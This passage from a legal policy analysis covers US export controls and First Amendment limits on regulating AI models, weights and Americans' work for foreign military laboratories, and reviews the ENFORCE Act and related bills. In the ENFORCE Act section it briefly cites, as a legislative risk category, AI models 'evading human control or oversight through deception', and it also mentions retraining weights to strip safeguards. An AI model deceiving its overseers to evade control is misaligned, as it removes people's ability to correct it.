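The government might add that a license requirement is milder than a ban, and Castel counted the chance to apply for a license in the government's favor. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, had seen licensing as the main problem because it made people ask permission before they spoke. *Humanitarian Law Project* does not settle the question because it concerned a criminal prohibition rather than a licensing scheme. BIS's presumption of denial for military intelligence would make its license requirement look much like a ban, and ECRA restricts ordinary judicial review. A judge who took the 1981 opinions seriously would want at least a quick decision on the license application and a way to challenge it.

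Calling the rule an activity control therefore does little to protect it. The government's chances of defending the rule depend mostly on whether it can name the foreign recipient, show that the American was working with that recipient, and explain why the help is dangerous.

### Advising a military laboratory

Suppose a laboratory run by Chinese military intelligence is training a large language model, and the training keeps failing. The laboratory asks a machine-learning researcher in Boston to find out why. She knows who runs the laboratory. In a series of private video calls, she studies its results and recommends changes, using only methods from published papers and sending no code.

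Her advice is a service to a military-intelligence user under section 744.6, so she needs a license.

She would probably lose, because the laboratory is a known military recipient and she is working directly with it. She would still have a serious First Amendment argument, since all she did was talk. But the fact that her methods were public would not be enough to protect her. International law was public too, and the Supreme Court still let the government stop the plaintiffs from teaching terrorist groups how to use it. The laboratory wanted her judgment about which of a thousand published methods would fix its model, which it could not get from the publications themselves.

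She might do better to rely on BIS's stated policy of leaving alone activities related to published material, and argue that advice on published methods is such an activity. BIS would answer that the secret military model she was diagnosing had not been published, and the policy is too vague to settle the dispute.

Now suppose she has never dealt with the laboratory and posts a public tutorial on the same methods, expecting Chinese military researchers to find it useful. Under the 1981 opinion she is like the university lecturer, and a license requirement would be presumptively unconstitutional. The government could try to show a grave and immediate danger, as the opinion allowed, but that would be hard to show for a general tutorial on training models.

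A lecture in Beijing may or may not count as a service to the laboratory. If a university invites her to speak at an open conference and some of the laboratory's staff attend, the talk should not become a service to them just because she knows they are there. If the laboratory arranges the event, chooses the topics and asks her to solve its problems afterwards, the government can compare her case to Griffith's.

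The hardest case is a question on a public forum. An engineer names the laboratory, describes the failed training run and asks for help, and she replies in the same thread. Everyone can read the answer, but she wrote it for a military user whose identity she knew. *Humanitarian Law Project* protects independent advocacy, and a reply to a request is not quite that. Still, one public answer would be hard to call coordinated work, and a court that did so would give researchers a reason to ignore anyone who named a foreign employer. If she and the engineer moved to private messages and worked through the problem together, her position would be much the same as on the video calls.

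## Publishing code, gun files and model weights

Publishing model weights conveys information, as a public tutorial on training models does, but anyone with enough computing power can also run the weights without understanding them. American courts first faced this mixture of speech and function in the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software, which scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. Officials worried that foreign armies and criminals would use it to hide from American intelligence agencies. Some of the programmers who wrote the software replied that they were only publishing their research.

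### The book and the diskette

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether its arms regulations applied to *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code of several encryption programs. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read; a computer has to translate it into object code before running it. The department said the regulations did not cover the book. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same source code, and the department classed the diskette as a defense article, on the same list as tanks and body armor.

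Karn sued and lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the department's classification, but not from hearing a constitutional claim. He assumed that the code was speech, found the rule content-neutral and upheld it under the *O'Brien* test for First Amendment claims. In 1997, after the Commerce Department had taken over regulating most encryption exports, an appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether code is speech.

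The distinction between book and diskette made some sense, since a reader has to type in a printed program before running it. It also let authors publish their code in print. Printing a large model is impractical, because a trillion weights would fill a billion pages at a thousand numbers a page. A ban on electronic release would therefore be a complete ban in practice.

### Snuffle and the law professor's website

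Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish it as a paper, as a program of fewer than four printed pages, and as English instructions that translated the program almost word for word. The State Department told him he would need a license for each, though it later dropped its claim over the paper. He sued, and during the lawsuit the Commerce Department wrote its own encryption rules into the EAR. Those rules counted posting encryption software where foreigners could download it as exporting it, and the usual exclusion for published software did not apply.

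A trial judge ruled for Bernstein, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Bernstein had filed statements from experts, who explained that source code lets cryptographers set out a method exactly and lets their colleagues test it. The government offered no evidence against this, but argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying any information to the user. The majority answered that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech. That answer is stronger now that people direct AI models in ordinary English.

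Judge Nelson dissented. He thought exporting encryption code was more like conduct than speech, because most people who want such a program want to use it, not discuss it. He accepted that Bernstein used the code to convey ideas, and would have let him argue that the rules were unconstitutional in his own case, but would not have struck them down for everyone.

Snuffle was an unusually good test case for the side arguing that code is speech. The program could not encrypt anything until someone added a missing function. Bernstein had also written it partly to show that the rules were absurd, since they controlled encryption programs but not the functions from which anyone could build one. The majority expressed no opinion on object code and did not decide whether the rules were content-based.

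In September 1999, the full Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* to rehear the case. The Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000, letting people post most encryption source code after notifying the government, and the rehearing never took place. Lawyers can still cite the panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code without a license, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software.

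In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, much as musicians use a score that most people cannot read. The court did not ask how Junger's own readers would use the code. It considered what the code could do when it turned to intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the harms are real and that its rule reduces them directly. The judges said that national security might justify the rule, but that the evidence so far did not settle the question. They sent the case back for the trial court to consider the relaxed rules, and never decided whether the old ones were valid.

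### DVDs and naval secrets

In the next case, the court agreed with the defendant that code is speech but ruled against him on everything else. Eric Corley published a hacker magazine whose website offered source and object code for decrypting DVDs. Film studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids distributing such tools.

In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit held that the First Amendment can protect computer code, even object code when one programmer is communicating with another. But it upheld a ban on posting a program that could make a computer decrypt a film. Congress had acted because of that capability, which the judges treated as separate from anything the code might teach a reader. They therefore found the law content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny.

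*Corley* is the government's best precedent on open-weight release. The defendant had posted a file for everyone, with no foreign customer and no private advice, and a court still stopped him. But Congress had banned the tools outright, whereas an export control requires people to ask an official for permission to post, so the Second Circuit did not have to consider whether a licensing system was fast or fair enough.

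The government won again in *United States v. Chi Mak* (2012). Mak, an engineer at a naval contractor in California, had conspired to send China technical data on Navy systems. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction, finding the export restrictions on technical data content-neutral and narrow enough to pass intermediate scrutiny. Those restrictions exempt information already in the public domain, so the case offers little guidance on whether the government may stop someone from publishing information that isn't yet public.

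The ACLU (2024), in a letter to Congress with three other groups, cites *Chi Mak* as an example of a narrow rule. The rule in that case covers "technical data", meaning information required to design, produce or operate munitions. A general-purpose model can help with munitions but also with nearly everything else, so a rule covering the whole model would restrict all those uses. This is a reasonable use of the case, and it also suggests that a control limited to weights for a dedicated weapons system would be easy to defend.

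### Printable guns

Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, publishes files from which a 3D printer can make a working plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department ordered it to take its files down. The company sued, and in 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to block the restriction while the case continued. The ACLU letter overstates that decision by listing it among those upholding controls on technical data. The majority relied on the danger of letting the files out before a final ruling and did not decide whether they were speech. One judge dissented, calling the restriction a prior restraint.

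The federal government settled with Defense Distributed in 2018. New Jersey then acted against the group, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts, first with a warning letter from its attorney general and then with a criminal statute. The statute forbids anyone to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts. Defense Distributed now screens its visitors and refuses to give the files to unlicensed people in New Jersey.

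In February 2026 the company lost its First Amendment challenge in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. The Third Circuit agreed that computer code can be speech, but held that courts may not assume that it is, because some code is purely functional and the First Amendment does not apply to it. The Sixth Circuit had relied on a comparison between code and musical scores. The Third Circuit rejected it because a score cannot carry out a task just by being written. It added that an act is not protected speech just because it teaches something, and gave bank robbery as an example.

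Courts in the Third Circuit must now consider what kind of code a file contains, who is communicating with whom, how they use the code, what it is for, and what it conveys, if anything. Defense Distributed's complaint included too few facts for that analysis. It listed file types without explaining which ones a printer could use, and asserted that every file had scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The trial judge had invited the company to add facts, and it declined. The appeals court upheld the dismissal without deciding whether the gun files are speech, which level of scrutiny would apply or whether the statute is a prior restraint.

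Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) describes the ruling as improving technology companies' chances of protecting their code, but that is true only where judges had not yet said whether code could be speech. Under *Junger*, source code is protected speech from the start in Ohio, whereas this ruling requires a publisher in New Jersey to explain what the code expresses, and that difference could decide a case.

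Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to resolve that disagreement by deciding whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". According to the Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, then filed a response on November 25, 2026, at the Court's request. As of early December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

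### Whether weights are speech

All these cases involved files that a person had written or designed. A training algorithm produces a model's weights, and the developer could not write them by hand or explain most of them individually.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. In a passage quoted by the ACLU, he wrote that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights "function solely as machine-readable instructions". Mark and Scher (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Governing AI R&D*. They think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms developers use to train and run models, because engineers write these in readable languages and discuss them with one another. Nobody discusses trillions of parameters in that way, and Mark and Scher compare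 weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect.

The comparison is fair, but the precedent does not support it. The Ninth Circuit left object code undecided because Bernstein's program contained none, and the Second Circuit later treated object code as potential speech. The fact that no one can read a file directly is also not enough reason to dismiss it, since a digital photograph is a long list of numbers too. The government's better argument is that a weights file contains no particular message until a user asks for something, whereas a photograph file produces one picture that somebody chose to share.

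Developers have three serious replies. The first is that researchers learn from weights by experimenting on them, altering them and taking them apart to find out how a model represents facts or why it refuses a request. A developer that releases weights with a paper and training code lets other scientists check its work, much as Bernstein wanted to do. This argument fits the Third Circuit's test well, because it depends on evidence about actual use, but it is weaker when nearly everyone who downloads a model just wants to run it.

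Developers can also argue that a language model is a tool for making speech. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. Mark and Scher accept that text people create with a model is probably protected. If so, a government that controls who may have the model also controls a means of writing. But the newspaper tax applied only to the press, and only to larger publications. A rule meant to stop models from helping with weapons would burden writers incidentally, and they could still use other models.

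The third reply is that releasing weights may express the developer's own views. A company decides during training how its model will discuss religion or politics, and it might release the weights to show that its approach is better than a competitor's. A court could see this as an editorial choice, but the government could answer that it would have required a license even if the company had trained the model to express the opposite views.

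Judges have said little about how the First Amendment applies to AI models, and no appeals court appears to have ruled on weights. In May 2025, a federal trial judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over the suicide of a boy who had used the chatbot service Character.AI. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the model's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment rights. The ruling concerned replies to users, not the distribution of weights.

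A well-prepared developer would probably persuade a court that the First Amendment applies to at least some open releases. It would need statements from researchers about what they do with the weights, as Bernstein had from cryptographers. Its case would be easier if the government restricted the entire system, which, as the ACLU points out, would include source code. A rule that covered only the weights file and left the developer free to publish its code and papers would give the government its best chance of arguing that no speech is involved. Even if that argument failed, a court following *Junger* or *Corley* would apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government could still win.

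### What a licensing scheme has to include

If publishing weights is speech, a developer could demand the safeguards that *Freedman v. Maryland* required for film licensing. Under *Freedman*, the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, go to court itself and bear the burden of proof, and a judge must review the decision promptly. The justices have since disagreed about whether every licensing scheme must require the censor to go to court. Other cases forbid giving an official unlimited discretion over who may speak.

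In 1999 the EAR failed almost every part of this test. The Commerce Department had to decide an application within 90 days or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. If it refused, the applicant could appeal inside the department, which promised an answer "within a reasonable time". Courts could not review the final decision. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and the Ninth Circuit called this "little better than no constraint at all." Applicants had reason to keep quiet about the rules while the same officials considered their requests.

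The procedure is much the same today. The EAR still allow 90 days and permit referral to the President, and BIS can pause the 90-day period for several reasons, including consultations with other governments. Internal appeals still have no fixed deadline. Because ECRA rules out the ordinary lawsuit against an agency, a developer would have to bring a constitutional claim, as Karn did. Having to sue over a refusal that may itself take months is a poor substitute for prompt review. The delay alone could defeat the purpose of releasing a frontier model, because a newer model may overtake it in that time.

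The activity rule in section 744.6 limits officials' discretion better, at least for weapons, because a judge could apply its "material contribution" standard. For military intelligence, the presumption of denial gives officials little guidance on when to make an exception.

The government has a stronger argument now than it had in 1999. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for large events in a park, the Supreme Court held that content-neutral permit systems do not need all the *Freedman* safeguards. The Ninth Circuit had assumed that neutrality made no difference. If a court found a control on weights content-neutral, BIS might therefore not have to bear the burden of going to court. But the Court in *Thomas* still required clear standards and effective judicial review, so the EAR's weakness on judicial review would remain a problem under either *Freedman* or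 *Thomas*. A developer could also argue that a permit to use a park is nothing like a permit to publish.

Mark and Scher are more optimistic about licensing. They expect courts to permit a government approval system for AI models, even if the First Amendment applies, because it would include procedural protections. That may be right about a new statute with deadlines and access to a judge, but it describes the EAR poorly.

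There is also a much narrower exception for publications that would cause a national disaster. Under the Pentagon Papers case, the government would have to prove that a release would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a trial judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court reviewed the order. The damage from releasing weights might well be irreparable, because the developer cannot recall them. The government would find it far harder to show that the damage was certain and immediate, because someone would first have to download the model and then succeed in using it to do harm.

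Published software is excluded from BIS's export controls, with some exceptions. BIS would have to add open weights to those exceptions before it could require a license for them, and it has not yet had to defend such a requirement. But some releases may already be at risk of losing the exclusion. The ACLU and its co-signers note that it covers only software that people may pass on without restriction, and that developers often attach limits, such as a ban on harmful uses or on any use outside research. A ban on harmful uses does not necessarily stop people from passing the file on. But a developer that checked each user's identity and forbade further copying, to keep the model from criminals, would probably lose the exclusion, while one that took no precautions would keep it.

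### Publication under another name

A BIS rule that no U.S. person may "perform the activity of releasing model weights" without a license would restrict the same act as a rule that no one may publish weights. In *Bernstein*, the government tried a version of the argument that such a rule restricts conduct rather than speech, and Judge Nelson accepted that exporting source code was conduct. The majority replied that, on this view, distributing any scientific text in a specialized language could also become conduct. The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles* now supports the majority's view.

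The new name therefore does little to help the government on the main question. If weights are speech, a court will ask why the government is stopping someone from publishing them, whatever the rule calls it. If they are purely functional, the First Amendment does not apply and the government does not need the new name.

It could still matter because BIS might use an activity rule to get around ECRA's protection for informational materials, and because it could affect who may sue. Courts are reluctant to strike down an entire general law just because it sometimes affects speech. A city can require a building permit for a newspaper's printing plant, as it does for any other factory. Section 744.6 is also a general rule, so a developer that challenged the whole section would probably fail and would instead have to show that BIS could not apply it to its particular release.

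This advantage would disappear if BIS amended the section to mention publication. The *Bernstein* majority declined to treat the EAR's encryption rules as a general law, even though they also covered hardware, because the rules expressly regulated source code and put scientists under regular official scrutiny.

An activity rule can more easily cover private dealings around a release, such as giving a foreign laboratory the weights a month early. BIS could require a license for the early transfer without stopping anyone from publishing the weights.

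### A rule limited to dangerous capabilities

The government would have a better chance with a rule that covered very few models. Congress might require a license to publish weights only if testing showed that the model gave substantial help in making a biological weapon, beyond what other public sources provide. The tests would have to include versions of the model that an expert had retrained to remove its safeguards, because anyone who downloads the weights can do the same.

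Such a rule would meet several of the objections to broader ones. Under intermediate scrutiny the government needs evidence of a real harm, and a test result for a particular model is much better evidence than a general fear of AI. In May 2024, when models were much weaker, the ACLU and its co-signers said they knew of no evidence beyond speculation that AI systems appreciably increased such risks. A court would look at current results. A rule with a named test and a published threshold would also be hard to attack as vague. The Third Circuit rejected a vagueness challenge even to New Jersey's looser phrase "may be used", because whether a file can program a printer to make a gun is a question of fact.

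But making the rule narrower could also make it content-based. In *Corley* the dangerous function was decrypting a film, which the program did without explaining anything. A model that helps someone make a pathogen does so largely by explaining how. If BIS restricts a model because of what it can tell people, a judge may decide that the rule depends on the content of speech and apply strict scrutiny. The government might still win, since preventing biological attacks is about as compelling an interest as there is, but it would have to show that less restrictive measures, such as leaving the most dangerous biological data out of training or controlling the sale of laboratory materials, would not work.

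A rule about cyberattacks would be easier to defend on this point. If testers find that a model can break into computer networks by itself, the government can say it is restricting what the model does, as Congress did with the DVD program. A model that only taught its user how to break in would raise the same problem as the pathogen.

Foreign models weaken both the practical and the legal case for requiring a license to publish. The government must show that its rule reduces the harm, and an American license requirement does little if people can download an equally capable model from China. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any future ones should be narrow. ECRA itself directs BIS to consider foreign development and whether a control would work when it considers controlling an emerging technology. A license requirement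 for publication should therefore end once a comparable model is freely available, because it would then silence the American publisher without keeping the capability from anyone.

Congress would also have to fix the licensing procedure. A workable statute might give BIS 30 days to test a model and decide, let the developer publish if BIS missed the deadline, and require BIS to defend a refusal promptly before a judge who could examine secret evidence. A court could well uphold the refusal of a particular model's license if the statute had those safeguards and the test results were convincing. If the safeguards were missing, the developer could win even if its model was dangerous, because a court can strike down a licensing scheme for its procedure without deciding whether the government could have banned the publication by other means.

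## The ENFORCE Act and other bills to extend activity controls to AI

The most direct attempt to write an activity control for AI was the ENFORCE Act, introduced in May 2024 by Michael McCaul, the Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. It would have let BIS require licenses for what Americans do with dangerous AI models anywhere in the world. It would have set no new deadline for deciding license applications and given judges no new role. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Since then, members of Congress have mostly proposed controls on cloud computing or direct regulation of AI developers outside export law.

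### What the bill would have added to export law

The *ENFORCE Act* (2024), numbered H.R. 8315, would have made "covered artificial intelligence systems" a subject of activity controls under ECRA. A system was covered if it performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security and foreign policy. The bill gave three examples:

- making it substantially easier to design or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
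- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically in a wide range of targets
- evading human control or oversight through deception

The bill also covered any model that "could foreseeably be modified" to do these things, regardless of the developer's safeguards. A chatbot trained to refuse questions about pathogens would still be covered if it could answer them once someone removed the refusals. This test is sensible for weights that strangers can retrain, but it also disregards safeguards on hosted models, which customers cannot remove as easily. The bill also covered models that could "reasonably be expected" to have dangerous abilities because they resembled earlier models in which such abilities had emerged unexpectedly. BIS could therefore have acted before anyone tested a model, and perhaps before its developer had finished training it.

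This definition was temporary, and the Commerce Department had a year to write its own after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. It had to consider "technical and non-technical factors", but the bill did not require it to keep the three examples or set a minimum capability level. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, traced the interim wording to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI in its letter *Markup of H.R. 8315, the ENFORCE Act* (2024). The order applied only to models with at least tens of billions of parameters, while the bill set no minimum size.

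The bill would have given the President power over U.S. persons' activities "relating to specific covered artificial intelligence systems". It would also have let him require a license for activities that "may support" the design, development, production or use of such a system. Much of this wording came from ECRA's provision on weapons, but that provision requires licenses for weapons support, while the bill would only have allowed the President to require them for AI. The bill set no standard for granting or refusing a license. The same powers would have applied to other "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government had identified as essential to national security.

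Under section 744.6, whether the consultant in Seattle who tunes a model for a Chinese cloud company needs a license depends on what she knows about the model's users. The ENFORCE Act would have let BIS require a license because of what the model could do, even if all its users were banks. *Bipartisan Group Introduces Legislation to Control Exports of AI Systems* (2024), a summary by the law firm Fenwick, accordingly lists control over American support for AI development as a separate power from control over exports.

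Another clause would have changed IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. The exemption currently does not protect exports controlled under the Export Administration Act of 1979 for national security, or for foreign-policy reasons if the control promotes nonproliferation or antiterrorism. Congress has since replaced the 1979 act with ECRA, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee described the clause as updating an outdated reference. But the new wording would have excluded exports controlled for any purpose under the section of ECRA that sets out BIS's main licensing powers.

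The clause would also have made the exemption circular. ECRA forbids BIS to restrict exports of items that IEEPA protects, but IEEPA would have stopped protecting items once BIS restricted them under ECRA. A company that published model weights could reasonably have argued that a control must be lawful before it can remove an exemption, but a judge would have had to go beyond the amendment's wording to agree.

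### Whether it could have reached domestic training

Neither activity provision mentioned a foreign recipient. ECRA's existing list also omits the word "foreign" before nuclear devices and biological weapons, but this matters little because American companies do not sell such weapons domestically. Because they do train and sell AI models domestically, the ENFORCE Act, read literally, would have let BIS require a license to train a covered model in San Francisco, since that supports its development, or to offer the model to hospitals in Ohio, since that supports its use.

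The example about evading human control somewhat supports this reading. A model that deceives its operators is dangerous wherever it runs, so drafters concerned only with exports would have had little reason to include it. But they apparently took the example from the executive order, which dealt with domestic safety as well as foreign threats, and may not have considered what it would mean in an export statute.

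There are better reasons to read the bill narrowly. It allowed controls only "in order to carry out the policy" stated in ECRA, and that policy mostly concerns what foreign countries and dangerous groups obtain from the United States. The bill's official title described its purpose as stopping "foreign adversaries" from exploiting American AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race against China* (2024) defended the bill as clarifying BIS's power over exports "to foreign entities of concern". The sponsors probably intended that limit but did not write it into the bill.

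A court would probably have refused to read this wording as letting BIS license every large training run in the country. A rule connected to foreign access would have been harder to challenge. BIS might have required a developer to secure its data center before training a covered model, because a foreign government could steal the finished weights. It might also have required identity checks before the developer opened a hosted model to the public, because some users would be abroad. Both rules would govern work done entirely in California, but BIS could defend them as ways to keep the model from a foreign military.

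### The committee vote and the case for the bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the ENFORCE Act on May 22, 2024, by 43 votes to 3, according to the committee's *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) lists 12 sponsors, including four Democrats, and no action after that vote. Supporters tried and failed to attach the bill to the defense authorization act, which Congress passes every year and often uses to carry other measures. The full House never voted on the bill.

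McCaul first told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS had just revoked licenses allowing Intel and Qualcomm to sell chips to Huawei, but lacked "clear legal authority" over exports of AI systems. An American company could therefore sell its best model to a Chinese customer without applying for a license. This part of the argument mainly supports item controls, and eight months later BIS tried to create an item control for closed weights without a new law.

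The case for the activity control depended more on the sponsors' other concern, that Americans might work in Chinese AI laboratories. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the leading Democratic sponsor, wanted to ensure that "American researchers and firms" did not strengthen China's military and surveillance state, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Bipartisan Coalition Introduces Monumental Bill*. Item controls and section 744.6 can both miss an American researcher in a Chinese laboratory. The sponsors therefore identified a real gap, although neither the committee's summary nor McCaul's remarks included an estimate of how many Americans worked in these laboratories.

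Supporters also stressed that the bill itself restricted nothing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued that the bill merely gave the government tools to use when necessary, and that BIS could fit each control to a specific threat. The think tank compared frontier models to ballistic missiles, except that copying a model across a border costs almost nothing. Opponents worried about the discretion the bill gave the government, since a later administration could use the same powers much more widely.

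When the committee announced the bill, it said the bill would give BIS no authority over "existing systems". The text contained no such exception, so the statement was true only if no model available in 2024 met the bill's definition. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) described the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model as "unprecedented". A model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own closely fits one of the bill's examples, so the ENFORCE Act would probably cover some commercial models today.

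### Objections from civil-liberties groups and the software industry

The day before the vote, the ACLU and three other groups warned that the bill would let the Commerce Department "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems. Anyone who posts a model online makes it available abroad, so an export control can also restrict publishing within the United States. The groups were particularly worried about researchers and journalists who examine models for discrimination, since they can learn more with access to the weights. The groups also noted that much AI research had relied on freely shared work, including AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, and the programming tools PyTorch and TensorFlow.

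The letter correctly objected that the words "such as by" made the three listed dangers only examples, so the final definition could have been even broader. The groups also argued that the bill would raise First Amendment problems by covering source code, which the Sixth Circuit had held to be protected speech in *Junger*. They asked Congress for language, either in the bill or in a committee report, telling BIS to make sure that its exclusion for published software covered open AI systems. They did not ask Congress to abandon the bill.

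SIIA went further and urged the committee not to advance the bill. It argued that licensing would delay American releases and give an opening to foreign companies that took fewer precautions. This argument is strong where foreign developers offer comparable models, but weaker for models well ahead of their foreign rivals, which the bill was mainly meant to cover.

The association also objected that AI models are hard to license because they are "constantly learning and adapting". That description was misleading, since a typical model's weights stay fixed until its developer trains it further. Still, developers update their models often, and BIS would have had to decide how much an update could change a model before the developer needed a new license. SIIA noted that a national commission on AI had recommended export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, not on models, partly for this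 reason.

SIIA's most practical objection was that nobody had agreed on how to measure the dangers the bill described. It wanted Congress to wait while the government built up the reporting process in Biden's executive order and funded the new U.S. AI Safety Institute to test models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, which ended the reporting process SIIA had offered as the alternative. Without an agreed test for "high levels of performance," a company would still have had difficulty determining whether it needed a license.

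McCaul said BIS could control closed systems without "affecting open-source models", but The Register, a technology news site, found no explicit exception for them in the bill. The bill left in place the EAR's exclusion for published software, which supporters could cite, but BIS wrote that exclusion and can change it, as the Commerce Department did for encryption software in the 1990s. The bill also allowed license requirements for transfers of covered systems that were "not subject to control" under ECRA, which could have included published systems.

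BIS exempted open weights in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, so McCaul's prediction about how officials would behave was reasonable, but he could not promise that a later administration would do the same. Two sentences in the statute, one protecting published models and another requiring a foreign recipient, would have answered much of the opposition without weakening the control on Americans who work in Chinese laboratories.

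### No successor in 2026

No bill introduced in 2026 appears to revive the ENFORCE Act's general power over Americans' work on AI. McCaul has since turned to how BIS handles applications. His new bill would impose a presumption of denial for exports of sensitive technology, according to the Office of Rep. Michael McCaul's *McCaul Advocates for Stronger Export Controls at Foreign Affairs Committee Markup* (2026).

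The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved several other export-control bills in April 2026, as the House Select Committee on the CCP reported in *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. One would stop sales of essential chipmaking equipment to China, and another would reward people who report violations to BIS. A third, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, targets foreigners who extract the key features of closed American models, for example by sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. In August, senators addressed the same problem in the *BLADE Act* (2026).

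These extraction bills target outsiders who take a model's capabilities without permission, whereas the ENFORCE Act would have restricted Americans who shared their own work willingly. A law against extraction would not stop a company from publishing its weights or an engineer from taking a job in Hangzhou.

The executive branch also had less reason to ask for a new ENFORCE Act after it restricted AI models under existing law. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used ECRA's provision for emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence exports to restrict two Anthropic models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

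### The Remote Access Security Act

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS license remote access, which is a service, as well as exports and transfers of items. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting the American chips they are not allowed to buy. The brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that rented chips could add at least 60 percent to China's supply of advanced computing power in 2026.

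Unlike the ENFORCE Act, this bill applies only when the user is foreign. Baker McKenzie quotes the House definition, which covers access by "a foreign person" to any item subject to the EAR, through a network and from a different location than the item. The Secretary of Commerce must first determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could enforce the resulting rules against both foreign and American companies, so a cloud provider could not avoid them by hiring no Americans.

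The House version could apply to AI models as well as chips. A closed model stored in Virginia is subject to the EAR, and a foreign customer who sends it questions is arguably using it remotely. Baker McKenzie and IAPS read the definition as covering software that a company runs for its customers, which would include a chatbot. BIS would then have a much clearer basis than it has now for licensing foreign use of hosted models. The definition does not require the user to be abroad, so it might also cover a foreign student in Ohio whose questions go to the server in Virginia.

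The Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in December 2025, is much narrower than the House version. It covers only users outside the United States who are connected to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. It applies only to items on the Commerce Control List that customers reach through "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing power on which they run their own software. The Secretary must also find that use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk, while the House version requires only that it could pose one.

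That version would not give BIS power over an ordinary chatbot, because a chatbot is a finished product, not rented infrastructure. Another obstacle is that BIS repealed the list entry for model weights in November 2026, so no entry now covers them. The Senate text borrows the ENFORCE Act's three dangers almost word for word, but uses them to describe what a foreign customer might train on American chips. It would expire after ten years and require the department to keep Congress informed of planned rules.

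IAPS thinks the Senate version is too narrow even for chips. A Chinese company could avoid it by training its model on a managed platform instead of renting bare machines. On a managed platform, the cloud provider handles much of the computing setup. IAPS recommends covering such platforms while keeping the limit to listed items. It does not oppose power over hosted models but says Congress should set careful limits if it grants that power. This seems right, because members who vote to close a loophole for rented chips may not realize they are also authorizing controls on who can use a chatbot.

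The Senate Banking Committee had not settled the text when IAPS made its recommendations after the June 2026 order, and the bill has not become law. BIS's November rule on data centers has since partly addressed the problem, but it covers only chips abroad, while either version of the bill could also cover chips rented in the United States. A milder proposal from June, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspicious customers to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

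None of this would restrict an open-weight release, because someone who downloads a file and runs it on her own computer is not accessing an American server remotely. The bill also would not stop an American engineer from advising a Chinese laboratory by video call, which was the gap that most concerned the sponsors of the ENFORCE Act.

### Senator Hawley's two bills

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, addressed work for China and domestic AI deployment in separate bills. In January 2025 he introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it, restrict investment, and bar Americans from doing AI research and development in China or with a broad range of Chinese organizations.

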